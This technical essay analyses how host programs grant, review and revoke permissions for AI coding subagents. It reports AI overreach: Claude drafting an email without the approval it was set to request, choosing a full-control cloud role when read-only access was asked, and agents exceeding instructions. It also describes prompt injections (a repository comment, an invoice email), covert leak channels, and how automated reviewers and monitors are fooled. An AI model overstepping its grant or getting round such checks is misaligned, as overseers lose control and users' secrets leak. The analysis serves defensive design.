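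The user's consent has to be deliberate. An address in a pasted message isn't enough to show consent, because people paste text that others wrote. The Anthropic employee in the February 2026 exercise gave Claude Code an instruction to send credentials to an outside address by pasting such text.

But agents often discover what they need halfway through a job. The developer who asked whether an upgrade would break the build may not know where the library's release notes are, and finding them is part of what they wanted to delegate. By then the developer may be in a meeting, so there is no ordinary user action that can also grant access. The host program can open a dialog and ask them to choose a site, but if the parent suggests `docs.example.org` and the developer clicks "OK", the dialog has turned back into an approval prompt.

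A model that infers consent from the user's request is guessing what the user would have chosen, whereas in a powerbox the user's choice determines the permission exactly. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot with the permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The prompt may well have implied a draft, but the only ways to prevent the guess were to block the action or remove the tool.

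The parent can't choose for the user, because it can't grant a permission it lacks. But a host program can treat whatever the developer chose at the start as already approved for a suitable child, and prompt only for unforeseen needs. If the developer entered `docs.example.org` when setting up the task, the release notes child could start without a prompt, and the developer would see one only if the child later requested `docs-example.org`.

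## Approval by standing rules or by a reviewing model

Developers who don't want to answer a prompt for every child can use standing rules, written by them or an administrator, that specify in advance which permissions a child may get. They can also have a second model review each request and answer for them. Codex and Claude Code support both approaches.

### Ceilings and advance approvals

Some standing rules set the ceiling. If `docs.example.org` is within it, someone may grant a child access, but the host program still has to request approval. Other rules approve a permission in advance, so a child that fits the rule gets it without a new request. In the formula, ceiling rules determine C and advance approvals add to G.

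Advance approval is easy to mistake for a ceiling in Codex's settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes "requirements", which an administrator sets and users can't override. One of them, `allowed_domains`, lists hosts that sandboxed commands may reach. Users can normally add hosts of their own, so the list only approves its hosts in advance. It becomes a ceiling if the administrator also turns on `managed_allowed_domains_only`.

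Other requirements can only take permissions away, as a ceiling should:

| Requirement | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `allowed_permission_profiles` | Refuses every permission profile that isn't on the list |
| `denied_domains` | Blocks the listed hosts, even if a user allows them |
| `deny_read` | Keeps the listed files unreadable |
| `mcp_servers` | Enables a server only if its name and its command or address both match |
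| `[rules]` | Adds command rules that can ask or forbid, but never allow |

These limits have gaps. The list restricts profiles only by name, and Codex merges profiles with the same name, so a user's own file can add a folder to a listed profile, as an OpenAI example shows. Profiles also apply only to sandboxed commands, so a profile no longer limits a command once someone approves running it outside the sandbox. The formula's ceiling would still limit that command.

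If Codex can't download the organisation's cloud policy and has no valid saved copy, it runs without that policy. An administrator who puts the same requirements in a file on each machine should keep them in force, because Codex uses that file for any field the cloud policy hasn't set.

PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a managed setting for administrators, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. This stops a developer from saving a broad allow rule, but it also discards any deny rule a developer has added.

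Administrators can supply subagent roles too, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these take precedence over project and user roles with the same name. A company could distribute its own `release-notes-reader`, with an MCP server that reaches only documentation sites, and a role defined in a downloaded repository couldn't replace it. The company would then be approving that access in advance for every child with the role, in every project.

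A standing rule applies regardless of the task, and people tend to write broad ones. Anthropic says that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which are nearly equivalent. OpenAI's staff found that a colleague's configuration always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox.

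### Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review sends approval requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. The reviewer handles these requests:

- shell commands that need more access than the sandbox gives them
- network connections that the sandbox or a policy has blocked
- edits outside the folders the agent may write in
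- calls to MCP and app tools that require approval
- visits by the agent's browser to a new site
- requests through the `request_permissions` tool

The reviewing model doesn't review anything the sandbox already allows. Prompts about controlling desktop apps still go to the user. When approvals are set to "never", as they are for the parent in the library upgrade example, it has nothing to review.

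OpenAI's list doesn't mention starting a subagent. A child whose role already includes network access might therefore start without a review, and the reviewer would assess only its later requests for additional capabilities.

The reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, although it rarely does. OpenAI describes how the risk level affects the decision:

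| Risk level | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Low or medium | Can run if the policy allows it |
| High | Can run only with enough user authorisation and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | Refused |

User authorisation means evidence in the conversation that the user wanted this action. Suppose the test child asks to run `make test` outside the sandbox. If the developer had written "run the tests against version 5, outside the sandbox if necessary", the reviewer would have good reason to approve. But the developer asked whether the upgrade would break the build, and didn't mention running anything.

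Codex doesn't run the action if the review times out or fails, for example because Codex can't parse the reviewer's answer. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't show that the action was unsafe.

After a refusal, the agent gets the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It has to find a safer way or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal with `/approve`, which covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

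### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode can review a tool call whether or not it crosses a sandbox boundary. File reads, searches and edits inside the project run without review. Shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and calls that start subagents go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each one. Narrow allow rules let a call skip the classifier, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run.

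Anthropic describes checks at three points in a child's life:

1. When the parent tries to start a child, the classifier compares the task with what the user asked for, and can refuse. This has to happen before the child starts. Inside the child, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the parent requested would look authorised.
2. While the child works, its calls go through the same rules and classifier as calls from the main conversation.
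3. When the child finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did before the parent gets the report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code adds a security warning to the report but still delivers it.

The last check can't undo anything the child has done. Its warning is still useful for the release notes child, whose report could carry a prompt injection to the parent, but it may come too late for a child that can publish code.

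Anthropic's classifier receives less of the conversation than OpenAI's reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agents' tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Those explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and a malicious web page can't insert instructions directly into its input. However, the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

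Anthropic found that the classifier did worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions when its input included explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can allow a harmful action or refuse a harmless one, and making it stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second. Anthropic's two-stage classifier shows this tradeoff. A fast first stage answers yes or no and is biased towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the calls that the first one flagged. In the March 2026 tests, the second stage cut wrong refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%.

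The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures from April 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved, so it wrongly refused at most 0.9%. Users approve nearly everything, so the sample may include harmful requests that the reviewer was right to refuse or wrong to allow. On artificial tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run remote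 code, steal secrets or upload files. Including injections that delete or tamper with data raises the miss rate for injections to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses too minor to matter. They don't give the sizes of the test sets.

Results from later tests of Claude Code's auto mode vary widely. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the vendor had slipped into permission prompts. It blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that it allowed. About one in ten commands (110) got past both.

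Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried artificial attacks inside real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from memorised fixes.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with a much worse result. The test's 128 scenarios varied the risk of the task and how many objects an action could affect. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and refused 22 of 111 harmless ones. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of call through without review, and that the classifier missed the other 64.

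| Reviewer and test | Sample | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, real calls | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% | |
| Claude Code, artificial leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code, commands slipped into prompts | 1,053 | 11% | |
| Claude Code, Apollo's attacks | Not given | 7% | |
| Claude Code, stress test | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
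| Codex, requests users had approved | Not given | | 0.9% |
| Codex, artificial overreach | Not given | 9.7% | |
| Codex, three kinds of prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% | |

The spread in these rates suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how ambiguous the user's wishes are. A clearly dangerous command is much easier to judge than a deletion that might be slightly larger than the user meant. The tests differ too much for the rates to rank the two products, and Besthub.dev notes that its 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

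Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The more useful comparison is within Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. The sandbox and Auto-review together prevented about two thirds of those. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

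No reviewer in these tests had to approve a grant for a subagent. Nearly all the tests measure single actions, while a grant covers many. Wrongly approving a grant could therefore do more damage, but the reviewer would be judging a complete list of hosts, commands and limits rather than a single shell command.

### Whether this is still explicit consent

A standing rule can be explicit consent. A developer who writes that a release notes reader may contact `docs.example.org` has chosen that host for that role, even if they wrote the rule months ago. A rule that allows every Python command is explicit only in form, since few people who write one have thought through what it permits.

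A developer who turns on a reviewing model agrees to how requests will be decided, but hasn't agreed to any particular host or command and may never learn that a subagent asked for one. Many Claude Code users haven't chosen the reviewer either, because auto mode, which uses one, is now their default.

Codex's rule for high-risk actions comes closer to explicit consent, since the reviewer has to find evidence that the user authorised the action. But models seem to get this judgement wrong more often than any other. In the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had usually identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

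When a model approves a request, the grant record should name that model and whoever turned it on, rather than naming the developer as the issuer. Otherwise, someone investigating a leak later will find a record of consent that the developer never gave.

### Which grants to keep for a person

Reviewing models are more consistent than people over long sessions. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's block rate stayed flat while the testers' fell. Reviewing models also interrupt people far less. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed approval and only 3 reached the user. Without reviewing models, many developers would turn off the checks altogether.

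Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent doing the work, because that agent is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. An incident at Anthropic shows why this separation matters for grants. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

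The objection is that the developer sees no prompt, and may find out about a wrong approval only from a log or from the damage. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless. The Codex app lists each review with its outcome, and can show the risk level, so a developer who looks can find mistakes afterwards. By then a bad setting can still be corrected, but it is too late to prevent the theft of a key.

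Even the companies that build these reviewers keep some decisions away from them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also has "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. (A model applies this rule, so it is less dependable than a blocked host.)

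For grants to a child, the two views would probably divide the decisions like this:

| Grant | Someone who trusts the reviewer | Someone who doubts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read one public documentation site, with no access to files | Reviewer | Standing rule for that site, otherwise a person |
| Run the tests offline, in a copy of the project | Reviewer | Standing rule |
| Use source code and the network together | Reviewer, if the user clearly asked for it | Person |
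| Change a production system | Person | Person |
| Anything above the ceiling | Nobody | Nobody |

The doubter's division is better for now, at least for the third row, because a wrong approval there could leak the source code. Even a miss rate of a few per cent is high for a leak that nobody can reverse.

Standing rules can reduce the number of approval questions. In its internal use of Codex, OpenAI keeps a short list of approved hosts, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar hosts. Auto-review handles requests that cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar combination for its always-on agents, with rules that users write and a separate check before an agent acts. A host program for subagents with more capability than their parents could also ask a person to review any request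 that combines private data with network access.

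## How a parent can use the permissions of its child

The main objection to elevation is that the parent writes the child's task and reads its report, so it can use the child to do things it isn't allowed to do itself. In the library upgrade example, the parent can't contact `docs.example.org`, but it can tell the release notes child what to look up there and get the answer from the child's report.

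*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists, as one of the ways authorisation can fail, an agent that lacks a permission launching another agent to act for it. A parent using an elevated child looks much the same from outside. The difference is that an issuer agreed to the child's extra permissions, so whether the parent's use of the child is authorised depends largely on what the issuer agreed to.

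### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the company gave it the right to write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

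Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem was that the compiler had permissions from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which source's permissions to use when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed permissions from more than two sources. Hardy's remedy is the capability, the kind of unforgeable reference that Hydra used. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

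An elevated child also serves two parties. It gets its network permission from the issuer and its task from the parent. If the parent includes source code in the task and asks the child to search for it online, the child uses the issuer's permission to send out the parent's data.

With agents, the harmful request may be buried in ordinary text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the subagent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can check the credential but has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

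*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the confused deputy problem. If R is the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs, the problem occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R. If the parent takes the user's place, an elevated child meets this condition whenever it uses its grant, because the grant covers resources the parent isn't permitted to access. The condition can't distinguish proper use of the grant from abuse.

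### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority in *Paradigm Regained*. A program's permissions determine what it can do directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he lacks permission.

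This is common and often harmless. In *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of the two terms, Alan Karp points out that visitors to a website have no permission to read its home page file, but the web server reads the file and shows them the contents. Mark Miller adds that a confused deputy is one of many faults that give someone more authority than anybody intended.

The formula for E limits permissions. Starting the release-notes child doesn't change the parent's permissions, but it increases the parent's authority. The size of the increase depends on what the child will do for the parent.

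Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound authority. The cautious way considers only what each program can reach, and assumes that every program passes on everything it can. Under that assumption, the parent gains everything the grant allows. The other way gives a tighter bound by taking the programs' behaviour into account. Ordinary software is a better basis for a tighter bound than a language model, because a prompt injection can change the model's behaviour. For example, if the only way to give the child a task is a form that accepts a library's name and two version numbers, the parent can't use the child to send a password, whatever either model does.

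Even by the cautious measure, elevating the child gives the parent less access than giving it the network directly, because the parent can affect only one host, through one tool, until the grant ends.

### What leaves in the task and comes back in the report

Suppose the repository contains a comment with an instruction for agents to include the project's configuration file whenever they ask about an upgrade. The parent follows it and pastes the file, which contains a password, into the task for the release notes child. The child enters part of the task, including the password, into the site's search box. The proxy lets the connection through because the host is allowed, and the password ends up in the site's logs even though every agent stayed within its permissions.

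An attacker can exploit this only if they can see what the site receives, which is unlikely for a well-run documentation site. But private data can also leak without an attacker. A parent might paste 200 lines of source code into its request to get a relevant answer, and the child might then search for the name of an unreleased product that appears in the code.

Removing the search box wouldn't close the channel completely. If the site has 64 pages and the parent can choose which one the child opens next, each request can reveal log₂ 64 = 6 bits to someone who reads the logs. Twenty-two requests are enough for a 128-bit key. This takes deliberate effort, so it matters mainly if an attacker controls the parent.

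The child can also return hostile text to its parent. For example, the release notes might include a line saying that a safe migration requires checking the project's deployment keys, and the parent might mistake this for its subagent's own finding. The immediate damage is probably just a misleading answer, but the parent could also read the keys and include them in the task it gives to another child that reads release notes.

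The test child is much harder to misuse because `run_tests` takes no arguments. The host program can start the child with a fixed task, so the parent decides only whether the tests run.

### DelegateGuard

DelegateGuard, which Tran-Truong and colleagues published in October 2026, is a monitor that checks every action that would move data. It runs outside the models. Each grant has seven fields, which might look like this for the release notes child:

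| Field | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder | The agent that may use the grant | `notes-7f3a` |
| Purpose | The job, as a path | `upgrade/release-notes` |
| Labels | The kinds of data it may move | Public text |
| Operations | What it may do with the data | Read, transmit |
| Sinks | Where it may send the data | `docs.example.org`, the parent |
| Depth | How many more levels of delegation it allows | 0 |
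| Revoked | Whether someone has cancelled the grant | No |

The monitor allows an action only if the agent holds a grant that covers the action's purpose and lists its operation, its destination and every data label. Every grant in the chain back to the user must also still be active. When an agent delegates, the child's purpose must fall within the parent's, the child can have only labels, operations and destinations that the parent has, and its depth must be smaller than the parent's.

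Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places where an agent might read hostile text, and three goals. The workflows were email triage, calendar scheduling, contract summaries, code review and customer follow-up. The hostile text appeared in a tool's output, in shared memory or in another agent's message. The goals were to make an agent send data to an outside address, create a child with extra permissions, or keep acting after the user had cancelled the task. The researchers paired each attack with a harmless run of the same workflow, because a monitor that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

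When the root grant (the first grant made from the user's request) was minimal, none of the 45 attacks executed and all 45 harmless actions went through. Tran-Truong and colleagues call this a conformance check. Each attack requested something outside the grant, so any correct implementation would have blocked it. Given the same attacks, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, so the models themselves offered little protection. Both are small, and a stronger model might refuse more often.

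The researchers then added one "convenience" destination, an external web address, to the root grant. The monitor worked exactly as before, but 30 of the 45 attacks executed. It still blocked the other 15, which were attempts to act after cancellation. This result matters most for elevation, because the issuer of a network grant also adds a destination.

In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B agents could exchange messages and retry once after a refusal. Without the monitor, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 of 45 leaked, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. Those nine were all the attacked runs of the code review task, where the agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The release notes child has the same weakness, since outsiders run the site it is supposed to contact.

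### Why checking permissions can't stop these leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code review leaks aren't a bug. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores the content and length of the message. If such a monitor permits a destination that outsiders can observe, an agent can send any secret there with the monitor's approval. The proof is short:

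1. Some agent may send something to the destination, so there is a harmless message that the monitor allows.
2. Replace the content of that message with a secret. Keep the agent, purpose, labels, operation and destination the same.
3. The monitor looks only at things that haven't changed, so it allows the new message too.
4. An outsider who can observe the destination reads the secret.

For the release notes child, the harmless message could be a search for `parser`, and the harmful one a search for a password.

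Step 2 assumes that the labels stay the same when the content changes. A monitor with accurate labels could detect that a message now contained private data. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that fetches the data attaches the labels, and agents can't remove them. But in its harder tests, DelegateGuard lets agents declare their own labels. Labels are hard to keep accurate once a model has rewritten the text. To be safe, a host program would have to treat everything the parent writes after opening the repository as if it contained source code, and would then refuse almost any task for a connected child.

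The other solution is to check the content of messages. DelegateGuard allowed three leaks in 26 attacks by an adversary who knew the rules. A monitor that blocked every message containing a marked secret allowed none, but it also blocked four of five harmless tasks, where sending that data to the user or to an internal record was legitimate. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend content checks only for destinations that outsiders can observe. That would suit the release notes child, which never needs to send source code to a documentation site. A simple text match would still miss a secret that the model had encoded.

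*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) found a similar limit with permissions enforced by seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematically proven security properties. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7% when the agent could use only the functions its task needed. All the remaining successful attacks used only those functions. About half paid the attacker with `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill.

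DelegateGuard also forbids elevation by delegation, because a child can't have a destination that its parent lacks. A new external destination has to be added through the root grant, after the user confirms it or an organisation's rule allows it. Normally the first agent would then hold the network permission too, which is what elevation is meant to avoid. A host program might instead issue a second root grant to the release notes child. DelegateGuard's check on actions would accept that, since it only requires a valid chain back to a user's grant, but Tran-Truong and colleagues don't test it.

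### Bounded Agents and forbidden combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses the case where each action is permitted but the combination isn't. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, yet doing both could leak the documents. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations and a single record, covering all the agents in a session, of the types of action they have taken. Before each action, a gateway outside the models checks whether the action would complete a forbidden combination. Delegation can add combinations to the list but never remove them.

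A forbidden pair applies in either order. Order matters for longer combinations, such as reading a document, copying it somewhere else and then sending the copy to a colleague. If every harmful outcome requires at least one pair on the list, no permitted sequence can produce a harmful outcome, because the gateway would block the second action of the pair. The proof assumes that the list is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway checks one action at a time.

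The evaluation has 3,154 instances:

| Test | Instances | Result with the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chains of delegation | 99 | All outcomes as expected |
| InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, and other direct harm to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 15% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary work under attack | 949 | Completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
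| AgentDojo, with the attacker's action inserted | 609 | Data theft fell to 0% in all four kinds of task |
| Muruaga's own tests | 43 | Blocked 23 of 24 attacks |

The two AgentDojo sets overlap, so the instances aren't all separate cases. On InjecAgent, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9% when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, so the result depends heavily on the list being complete. The attack that got through Muruaga's own tests split the reading and the sending between two sessions, and the system keeps no record across sessions.

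Useful work fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved such actions. The loss varied a lot by type of work. With simulated approval, completion didn't fall for travel tasks but fell by 13 points for tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program.

In the upgrade example, an obvious pair to forbid is reading source code and contacting an outside host. The parent reads the repository, so the gateway would then stop the release notes child from contacting `docs.example.org`, even if the child's task contained no code. The gateway records the types of action and doesn't track where the data went. Muruaga lets the user exempt a pair before the session starts, but exempting this pair to unblock the child would also remove the protection. A rule that accounts for order would work better, because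 it would forbid contacting the host only after an agent has read the code.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three in the same context, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, but warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail.

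| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | The children's reports | The repository | None directly |
| Release notes child | Web pages | Whatever is in its task | Requests to the site |
| Test child | Version 5's code | A copy of the project | A temporary folder |
| All three together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The parent passes on its own. The release notes child passes if its task contains nothing private, and the test child passes if a temporary folder that the host program later deletes doesn't count as a change. But together, the parent and its children have all three properties.

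Alhindi turns the rule into a test for a whole team. The test uses a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it can pass text to. The team fails if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, directly or along the arrows, and that agent can also change things or communicate.

Alhindi tried this on a team of five agents that pays a company's suppliers. Each agent passed alone, but the team failed because the agent that read suppliers' emails could send text to the others. In 40 live runs, the team received an email containing a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. No payment went to the attacker in those runs, but the next payment to that supplier could have. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple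 program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The attack took a path that the test had flagged, but the rates won't carry over to other systems because the experiment covered only one team, one email and one model (GPT-4o mini).

In the upgrade example, arrows run both ways between the parent and each child. The parent and the test child start with private data, which can reach the release notes child through its task. That child also reads untrusted pages and can contact the site, so the team fails.

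The child's task matters more than its report for protecting the source code. If the host program only enforces a set format for the report, the team still fails, because private data can reach the release notes child. The team passes if the host program instead keeps private data out of the task.

Alhindi runs the test before a team starts and doesn't cover agents that create other agents during the run. A host program could repeat the test whenever a parent requests a child, since a session with three agents has only a few arrows to check.

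### Keeping private data out of the task

The surest remedy is to keep secrets from any parent that can start a connected child. Applied strictly, this would rule out the upgrade job, because the parent has to read the repository. But the release notes child needs only the library's name and two version numbers, so the host program could start it before the parent opens any files and refuse to start connected children after that.

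Meta suggests a similar one-way switch, in which an agent uses the internet first and loses its connection when it gets access to internal systems. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system for running agents, applies this switch to containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Once a step in a plan has access to private source code, that step and all later ones have no network connection.

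The drawback is that the parent can't ask a second question after reading the code, even if it finds that the project relies on a function the first report barely mentioned. The host program also has to hold back the project's instruction files, which coding agents often load at the start.

A structured task avoids the problem with timing. Instead of writing a message, the parent fills in a few fields:

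```json
{"library": "parser", "from_version": "4", "to_version": "5"}
```

The host program inserts these values into a task the developer wrote in advance. It has to check each value against a list of real libraries and versions, since a field that accepted any text could hold a password. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends structured handoffs between agents but cautions that they don't eliminate leaks. With 200 libraries and 50 versions of each, the parent's choice could still convey log₂(200 × 50 × 50), or about 19 bits, per request. This is little more than two characters of text, but repeated requests would add to it. If the developer chooses the values, the parent can convey almost nothing.

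The child then doesn't know which functions the project uses, so it has to report every breaking change, and the parent has to pick out the relevant ones. This adds little work here, because the parent can read the code.

### Returning the answer in a fixed format

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent that reads untrusted text return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an instruction. It also keeps returned lists short, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

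Jacob and colleagues tested this on agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs, and prompt injections stopped succeeding in all three. The shopping agent gets two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A dishonest review can still earn a high score. Jacob and colleagues claim only to prevent instructions that change the agent's task, not false information.

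Scores aren't enough for release notes, but a short record for each change might be:

```json
{"function": "parse_file", "change": "renamed"}
```

The host program can check the function's name against the installed copy of version 4, and the type of change against a list such as "removed", "renamed", "new arguments" and "different behaviour". A sentence from the website would fail both checks. The format also excludes useful detail, such as how a function's behaviour has changed.

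The explanation can go to the developer without passing through the parent. Jacob and colleagues allow results that the user can read but the agent that chooses the actions can't. If the parent does need the text, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to request it in which the user sees the question, the untrusted source and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer before the main agent reads it. This check depends on the user noticing an instruction hidden in a plausible paragraph, so it works best for short answers.

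For the upgrade, the host program can combine a structured task with a fixed report and send the full notes to the developer. The parent can still learn something false about version 5, but it and the site can't write their own messages to each other.

Some jobs can't be handled through a form. For example, a connected child may need to see the code and discuss each attempt with the parent to find out why an online service rejects the project's requests. The issuer should then assume that the parent can do anything the child's grant allows, and approve the grant only if they would give the parent the same access.

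## Expiry, revocation and reuse of a grant

The developer approved the release notes subagent for one job. If it can still contact `docs.example.org` afterwards, the parent can send it there for a purpose the developer never approved. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title to mean a temporary permission that remains after the reason for it has ended, and argues that coding agents accumulate many of these because they usually keep their access for a whole task.

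### When a grant should end

A grant should end at whichever of these comes first:

| Ending | What it guards against | Release notes child | Test child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task finished | Reuse for another job | When it reports | When it reports |
| Time elapsed | A child that hangs or never reports | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Uses reached | Repeated use within the time limit | 40 requests | One run of `run_tests` |
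| Parent cancelled | Work that nobody wants any more | At once | At once |

The best time for a grant to expire is the end of the task, but the subagent decides when to report that it has finished, and a prompt injection could make it keep working instead. A time limit would end the grant even then. Codex, for example, gives each worker in a batch job 1,800 seconds by default.

A limit on uses is more effective against bulk copying than against the theft of a small secret. On a site with 64 pages, for example, the parent's choice of pages could leak a 128-bit key well within 40 requests.

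Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO that ends permissions when part of a task is done. In one example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO grants access under a rule written before the task began. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes that access from the model's options and refuses any attempt to use the old reference. Restoring access takes a new trusted event, such as a person's approval, and the model's explanation of why it needs the file doesn't count as one.

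PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse a closed permission, while a version without revocation allowed all ten. Both versions completed the tasks equally well, so ending permissions early did not reduce task completion in that small test. This second result is more useful, because PORTICO was built to block reuse.

### Cancelling a parent and its children

If the developer cancels the parent while the release notes child is fetching a page and the test child is waiting in a queue, stopping the parent's process doesn't stop either child. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in widely used agent frameworks, an action from a cancelled or timed-out run can still take effect. According to *Airlock* (2026), cancelling a run in OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't stop synchronous tools, which keep control until they finish, and CrewAI has no stop command.

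Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what the usual stop signals leave open:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A service accepts a cancellation | The service has tried to cancel the task | Children of the task and messages already passed on |
| A process exits | That process has ended | Remote tasks, queued work and scheduled jobs |
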